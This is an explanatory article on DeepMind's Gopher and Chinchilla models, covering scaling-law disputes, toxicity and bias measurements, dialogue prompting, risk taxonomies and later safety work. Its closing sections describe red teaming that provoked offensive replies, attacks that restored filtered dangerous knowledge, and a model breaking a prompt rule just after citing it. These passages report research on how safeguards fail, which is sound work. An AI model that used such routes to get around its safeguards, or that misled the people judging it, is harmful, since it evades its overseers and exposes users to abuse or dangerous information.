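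Hoffmann and colleagues suspected a flaw in how OpenAI had measured this. Engineers lower the learning rate gradually during training, and a model does best if the decline ends when training does. OpenAI had used one schedule for all its models and read off results partway through, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models with matching schedules and estimated the best division in three ways. In each case they fitted a rule of the form "best number of parameters ∝ computeᵃ":

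| Method | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| For each amount of compute, find the run with the lowest error | 0.50 |
| Fix nine budgets, vary the model size within each, and find the lowest point of the curve | 0.49 |
| Fit one formula for error to all the runs | 0.46 |
| OpenAI's law of 2020, for comparison | 0.73 |

An exponent of 0.5 means that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large.

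The formula in the third method shows what was wrong with Gopher. N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.339 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.285

The first term is the error that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because language is not fully predictable. The second is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited training text. For Gopher, the second and third terms are 0.05 and 0.22, so too little text added about four times as much error as too few parameters. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they are 0.09 and 0.14, a lower total.

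By the first method, a model of Gopher's size would need 17 times Gopher's compute and 5.9 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as MassiveText contains.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on roughly Gopher's compute. (DeepMind (2022) gave the number of tokens as 1.3 trillion in its blog post.) The ratio of text to size changed completely:

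- Gopher: 300 billion tokens ÷ 280 billion parameters = 1.07 tokens per parameter
- Chinchilla: 1,400 billion tokens ÷ 70 billion parameters = 20 tokens per parameter

Chinchilla scored about 67.5% on MMLU, 7.5 points more than Gopher. It did better on 51 of the 57 subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It averaged 65.1% on the BIG-bench tasks, against 54.4% for Gopher, and scored 82.3% on the high-school reading questions of RACE-h, against 71.6%. The two models differed less on common-sense tests, and they tied at 81.8% on PIQA. Chinchilla also predicted every part of the Pile better, but Hoffmann and colleagues gave this result less weight because a model trained on over four times as much text is more likely to have been trained on the test passages. Chinchilla also needs much less compute to run because it is a quarter of Gopher's size.

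The two training runs differed in more than size and amount of text:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers representing each token | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00004 | 0.0001 |
| Tokens per update | 3 million, later 6 million | 1.5 million, later 3 million |
| Optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) | Adam | AdamW |
| Float32 copy of the parameters | No | Yes |
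| Web pages, books, code and Wikipedia in the mix | 48%, 27%, 3%, 2% | 45%, 30%, 4%, 1% |
| Passes through MassiveWeb | 0.28 | 1.24 |

Chinchilla's tokenizer was slightly different as well. It no longer normalised special characters, which helped with mathematics and chemistry. Chinchilla also used more compute than Gopher, 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP compared with 5.0 × 10²³ by the approximation above. Under the fitted formula, this difference in compute accounts for only about a seventh of the predicted improvement.

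The optimiser and the float32 copy are harder to dismiss, because a 680-million-parameter model clearly improved when Hoffmann and colleagues tried both changes on it. Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher must therefore come from these engineering changes, but nobody trained a 280-billion-parameter model with them to find out how much.

A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the ratio of model size to training data. At 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/500 of Gopher's compute, the best model size was about 4.7 billion parameters according to OpenAI's law and about 2.9 billion according to DeepMind's first method. The team trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller model finished with the lower error. Together with the 400 other runs, this result is stronger evidence for the new ratio than the comparison between Chinchilla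 and Gopher.

### Disputes over the fitted law

The third method has attracted the most criticism. It gave an optimal model size of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, while the first method gave 67 billion. A 40-billion-parameter model would use up that budget after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter, three times Chinchilla's ratio. The stated uncertainty range for the exponent was also remarkably narrow, from 0.454 to 0.455.

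*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You, refitted the formula to data from 240 of the runs, recovered from a published figure, and got a substantially different result. The four researchers also argued that the original interval was implausibly narrow. Hoffmann's team acknowledged the problem. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the refit with more precise measurements of the figure, and found an exponent of about 0.50 and an interval more than forty times as wide as the published one. It also suggests an innocent explanation for the error. Researchers estimate such intervals by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data, and the narrow interval reappears if every refit starts from the values already fitted to the full data instead of from scratch. The corrected exponent agrees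 with the other two methods, which strengthens the case for equal growth, but the wider interval doesn't support the three-digit precision originally claimed.

The second method may have problems too. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of estimating scaling laws, cites 2026 work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the method's curve fitting.

Researchers also disagree about why OpenAI's and DeepMind's findings differed. According to Lourie and colleagues, Porian and colleagues in 2024 traced the gap to choices such as whether to count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, how long to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to tune the settings separately for each model size. That list does not include the schedule that Hoffmann's team had blamed. In their own experiments with small models, Lourie and colleagues found that the method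 of counting parameters made little difference. Lowering the learning rate during training made the law's predictions for larger models far more accurate, but a recognisable law appeared even without it. Neither mattered as much as thorough tuning, which small models need most. Many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million.

These disputes have not revived the old advice to put most new compute into model size. But developers have moved away from 20 tokens per parameter and now use more, whereas Gopher used fewer. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that ratio gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, which excludes the cost of using the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use can save money overall by training a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule calls for.

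## Tests of harmful output and conversation, and the safety work that followed

A model that learns to predict text also learns to predict any insults and stereotypes in it. DeepMind had deliberately left toxic text in MassiveText, so Rae and colleagues tested whether the larger models in the Gopher family wrote more toxic text than the smaller ones, recognised it better or described groups of people differently. They then turned Gopher into a chatbot and repeated some of the tests.

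### Toxic output

Each model generated 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each of about 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 snippets of web text. The team scored text with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. Its designers define toxicity as rudeness or disrespect likely to make someone leave a discussion.

All the models wrote more toxic text after more toxic prompts. The larger models matched the prompt's toxicity more closely, partly because they stay on the subject better, but this effect levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters. After a prompt that called a politician a racist and a sexist, the 44-million-parameter model drifted into garbled campaign news, which scored 0.10 for toxicity, while the 1.4-billion-parameter model added more insults and scored 0.59.

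The summary figures show much less of a trend. They give the chance that at least one of 25 texts scores 0.5 or more:

| | 44M | 1.4B | 7.1B | Gopher | 1.4B trained on C4 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After toxic prompts | 85% | 91% | 87% | 89% | 87% | 92% |
| After other prompts | 37% | 44% | 36% | 38% | 37% | 48% |
| With no prompt | 20% | 19% | 13% | 15% | 12% | 42% |

This measure can hide differences between models. If one in ten of a model's continuations is toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in a sample of 25 is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. A model that is toxic half the time would score only slightly higher, at nearly 100%. The average scores are therefore better evidence of how models respond to abuse.

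With no prompt, Gopher's text had an average toxicity score of 0.075, compared with 0.098 for its training text, so the model did not amplify the toxicity in that text. Rae and colleagues concluded that the choice of training text probably matters more than model size. A comparison of two 1.4-billion-parameter models supports this conclusion, since the one trained on C4 was less toxic on every measure than the one trained on MassiveText. However, the 7.1-billion-parameter MassiveText model was slightly less toxic than the C4 model after non-toxic prompts, so Rae and colleagues overstate the result when they say the C4 model was less toxic than every model trained on MassiveText.

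Larger models were also better at recognising toxic text. The team gave them up to 20 labelled reader comments, then asked whether a new comment was rude or hateful. Gopher reached an AUC of about 0.76, meaning it rated a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one about 76% of the time. The smaller models did no better than guessing, at 0.5, while Perspective API reaches 0.97 on its own evaluation. Gopher tended to label harmless comments about Muslims as toxic and to miss toxic comments about atheists. Perspective API also gives higher toxicity scores to harmless mentions of some groups, which may have distorted the measurements of Gopher's output.

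### Bias and dialect

The bias tests showed no consistent trend with model size. In one of them, the team began sentences such as "The plumber was a" for 76 occupations and compared the probabilities of female words, such as "woman" and "mother", with those of male words:

bias = log (total probability of female words ÷ total probability of male words)

A negative result means the occupation leans male. The team averaged the absolute values of the results so that male and female leans would not cancel out. Gopher leaned male for about two-thirds of the occupations, most strongly for carpenter and sheriff. It leaned female most strongly for dietitian and receptionist, and was close to even for doctor and scientist.

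Larger models showed slightly less average bias when the test sentence used "was", but not when it used "is". Average bias was also much lower when the team counted only the words "male" and "female" instead of a longer list. A change of tense should not affect how strongly a model associates plumbing with men, so a small trend in this test means very little.

A second test, Winogender, measures whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to. In "The technician told the customer he had completed the repair", the right answer is the technician. Accuracy rose from 53% for the smallest model to 71% for Gopher. Even in the larger models, it remained considerably lower on sentences that go against occupational stereotypes, and on those sentences it differed significantly between male and female pronouns.

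The team also had the models continue sentences about different countries, religions, races and occupations, and used another classifier to score how positive the continuations were. Those about Syria scored low and often contained "flee" and "escape". Rae and colleagues warned that forcing a model to be equally positive about every country might erase history. Sentences about "White" people also scored low, partly because writers seldom mention that someone is white unless the subject is race or racism.

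The dialect result depends less on the researchers' choice of words. At every size, the models predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in English associated with white Americans. Larger models improved on both at about the same rate, so the gap did not close.

### Gopher as a chat partner

Without a special prompt, Gopher often failed to answer questions. Given "What am I thinking?", it produced a first-person story, something like a blog post about films, and a string of further questions. All three are plausible continuations of web text.

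To make Gopher hold a conversation, the researchers wrote a prompt of about 800 tokens, almost 40% of what the model could process at once. The prompt describes a knowledgeable assistant called Gopher that is respectful, polite and inclusive and always tells the truth. It then gives a sample conversation, with both sides written by the researchers, in which the assistant declines to give a political opinion, refers a medical question to a doctor and asks the user to rephrase a message of random letters. The software adds the real user's message and a label for Gopher's turn, and the model continues the text. If the model starts writing the user's next message, the software cuts it off. This prompted version is called Dialogue-Prompted Gopher and has the same parameters as Gopher.

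Gopher's conversations could be fluent but factually wrong. In one transcript, it named Naomi Osaka as the winner of the 2021 women's US Open, which Emma Raducanu won. It also said that South America had no French-speaking countries and that e^(iπ) + 1 equals 2, when it equals 0. When the user asked whether it was uncertain about any of this, it answered no.

These errors have different causes. The tournament was nine months after Gopher finished training, so the model could not have learned the result, and Osaka had won the year before. The answer about South America is arguably right, because French Guiana, the paper's counterexample, is part of France. The mathematical answer is wrong. In another conversation, Gopher offered to look up the history of Prague Castle and then supplied dates. The prompt could make it write like a truthful assistant, but the model had no way to look anything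 up or check what it wrote.

Rae and colleagues expected further training on conversations to help. They searched MassiveWeb for pages laid out like interviews, with at least six paragraphs alternating between two speakers, and trained Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of this text. Human raters then chatted with the system and chose at each turn between replies from the new version and the original, both given the same prompt. In 1,400 ratings, people preferred the new version 50% of the time, with a margin of 4 percentage points. (The main text misprints the margin as 0.04%.) This extra training added little to a good prompt, but the result doesn't show that training for conversation is useless, because nobody had trained the model on people's judgments of its replies.

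The prompt did change how toxicity varied with model size. The team gave the prompted models 2,000 questions from RealToxicityPrompts, 500 from each of four levels of toxicity. Larger models no longer gave more toxic replies, and from 117 million parameters upwards toxicity tended to fall slightly as size increased, except after the most toxic questions. This may be because larger models were better at following the instruction to be polite. Researchers at Anthropic found the same pattern in their own models in 2021, so it was probably not unique to Gopher. However, both groups measured replies to ordinary toxic questions, which is an easier test than deliberately trying to make the model misbehave.

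### The taxonomy of 21 risks

Toxicity and bias are only part of what can go wrong. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, the risk paper published with Gopher, marked each of their 21 risks as "observed" or "anticipated":

| Area | Observed | Anticipated | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | 0 | Worse performance for some social groups |
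| Information hazards | 1 | 2 | Revealing private data from the training text |
| Misinformation | 3 | 0 | Bad medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | 0 | 4 | Cheaper disinformation campaigns |
| Human-computer interaction | 1 | 2 | Trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human |
| Automation, access and environment | 2 | 2 | Undermining the income of artists |

The taxonomy is a review of other people's research, with additions from the team's own expertise. It contains no new experiments, and the sample conversations that illustrate the risks are invented. Weidinger and colleagues did not compare how likely or severe the risks were. They also left out the benefits of language models, most harms from training them, and any risk that depended on abilities several years away.

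The paper applies the labels "observed" and "anticipated" loosely. It marks harm from bad medical advice as "observed", but its example is a test in which a chatbot based on GPT-3 told a fictitious patient to commit suicide. Its evidence that models lead users to act unethically is GPT-3's poor scores on tests of moral judgement. In both cases, researchers had observed the model's behaviour rather than actual harm to a person. The paper labels disinformation "anticipated", even though a student had already used GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News.

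Some of the paper's warnings apply to DeepMind's tests. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more. They also warned that reducing one risk can increase another, as when methods for reducing toxic output make a model less useful to minority groups. In the announcement, Rae and colleagues said existing benchmarks could not assess some important risks, such as people believing a model's false statements. Measuring that risk requires studying users as well as the model's output.

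Other researchers found the six areas useful as a starting point. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which collects risks from many published frameworks, chose a later version of the taxonomy as its first framework for sorting them because the taxonomy and its related papers were among the most cited in the review, it covered categories common to other frameworks, and its developers had updated it. These reasons are good ones for using the taxonomy to organise a database, but they do not show that its list was complete or its predictions correct.

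The 2021 taxonomy discusses weapons mainly as computer code that a model might help write. By 2025, developers were also worried about biological weapons. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons.

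### Why build the model at all

Rae and colleagues described safety as a central motivation for their work on Gopher. They argued that people need language to tell a machine what they want, particularly in subtle cases, and that the machine needs it to explain what it is doing. They pointed to three proposals for supervising systems whose work is too difficult for a person to judge directly. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from models that handle its parts, and a new model learns from the result. In recursive reward modelling, models help people evaluate work, and those evaluations are used to train models for harder tasks.

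All three methods require models that can follow human reasoning, so researchers need capable language models to test them. When Gopher appeared, experiments were at an early stage. One project had used recursive reward modelling to summarise books piece by piece, and another had simulated debate with a question-answering model as the judge. The Gopher paper tests none of the three methods.

The argument explains why safety researchers would want access to a model like Gopher. It is a weaker reason to make models more capable in general, because a model that follows reasoning well may also be better at misleading the person judging it. Nobody had yet tested whether debate or amplification would expose this.

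### Before or after pretraining

Rae and colleagues also argued that developers could deal with many harms better after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A large model is too expensive to retrain often, so mistakes made in pretraining persist, whereas later adjustments can be corrected quickly. The right behaviour also depends on the application, since a chat partner should avoid abuse but a translation program may have to reproduce it accurately. The same model may also have to both write polite text and detect abuse, which was one reason they kept toxic text in MassiveText. They made exceptions for leaks of private information and for poor performance in some languages and social groups, which developers can address during pretraining.

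Experiments suggest that filtering toxic text out of training data makes a model worse at detecting toxicity, although the effect can be small. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the Pile. Removing about 9% of the data for toxicity reduced harmful output by 18%, averaged over three measures, and reduced the ability to identify toxic text by 1%.

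Stronger support came from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text from C4, plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic text at first. The team then steered the models during text generation by shifting their internal activations along a direction associated with toxicity. After steering, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on none, though the benefit reversed when the share became too large.

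Li and colleagues explain this by arguing that when a model is trained on little abusive text, its internal representation of toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also damages those concepts. Training on more examples separates the representations. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the model's activations detected toxicity more accurately when the model's training data included 4chan text. However, the models were small and trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, less than a tenth of Gopher's total.

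*Deep Ignorance* is evidence for the opposite approach. Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, helped write it after moving to the UK AI Security Institute. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filter that needed the least computation discarded documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set. A more careful version used a classifier on part of the data to keep harmless documents that the blocklist would have removed.

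The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only after pretraining, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example from a search engine. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined such information with further training.

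These results suggest that the best time to address a harm depends on the harm and on who can alter the model. A model needs some knowledge of abuse to recognise it, but few applications need detailed knowledge of dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues were also concerned with models whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. DeepMind never released Gopher, so outsiders could not remove its safeguards by retraining it. Rae and colleagues had allowed for such findings, writing that each claim about timing was an empirical one. Their general preference for addressing harms later now looks wrong for knowledge that is dangerous in itself.

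### Red teaming, GopherCite and Sparrow

DeepMind's next projects tested and trained Gopher's conversational behaviour more directly. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used Gopher to write questions likely to provoke Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, and a classifier to find the offensive replies. This automated red teaming, or deliberate search for failures, uncovered insults and discriminatory jokes that the ordinary toxicity test had given little sign of. A determined user could therefore still draw offensive replies from a model with a low average toxicity score. Rae and colleagues report that the model sometimes mentioned a rule from its prompt just before breaking it.

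*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick et al., 2022) addressed confident errors with GopherCite, a version of the 280-billion-parameter Gopher trained to answer questions using web pages found by a search engine and to quote the passage that supported each answer. Reinforcement learning based on people's comparisons of its answers made the kinds they preferred more likely. Raters judged its answers plausible and supported for 80% of a selection of factual questions from Natural Questions and 67% of a selection from ELI5, which asks for longer explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

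Readers can check GopherCite's answer against the quotation, whereas RETRO's retrieved passages allowed this only indirectly. But web pages can be wrong, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions cover common misconceptions, GopherCite sometimes gave a false answer that its quotation supported well.

Later in 2022, Glaese and colleagues combined quotation with rules for conversation in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They built a chatbot, Sparrow, on Chinchilla, a smaller model than Gopher, and wrote 23 rules for it, such as not making threats and not claiming to be a person. They asked people to choose the better reply and to try to make the chatbot break a particular rule, and used both kinds of judgement in training. When Sparrow answered factual questions with evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. People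 who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, about a third of the rate for Chinchilla with only a prompt.

Training on people's judgements clearly improved Sparrow, although training Gopher on existing interviews had given no measurable advantage over prompting it. But training on judgements did not remove biases that show up only across many replies, and Sparrow did worse on some stereotype tests than the prompted model it started from.
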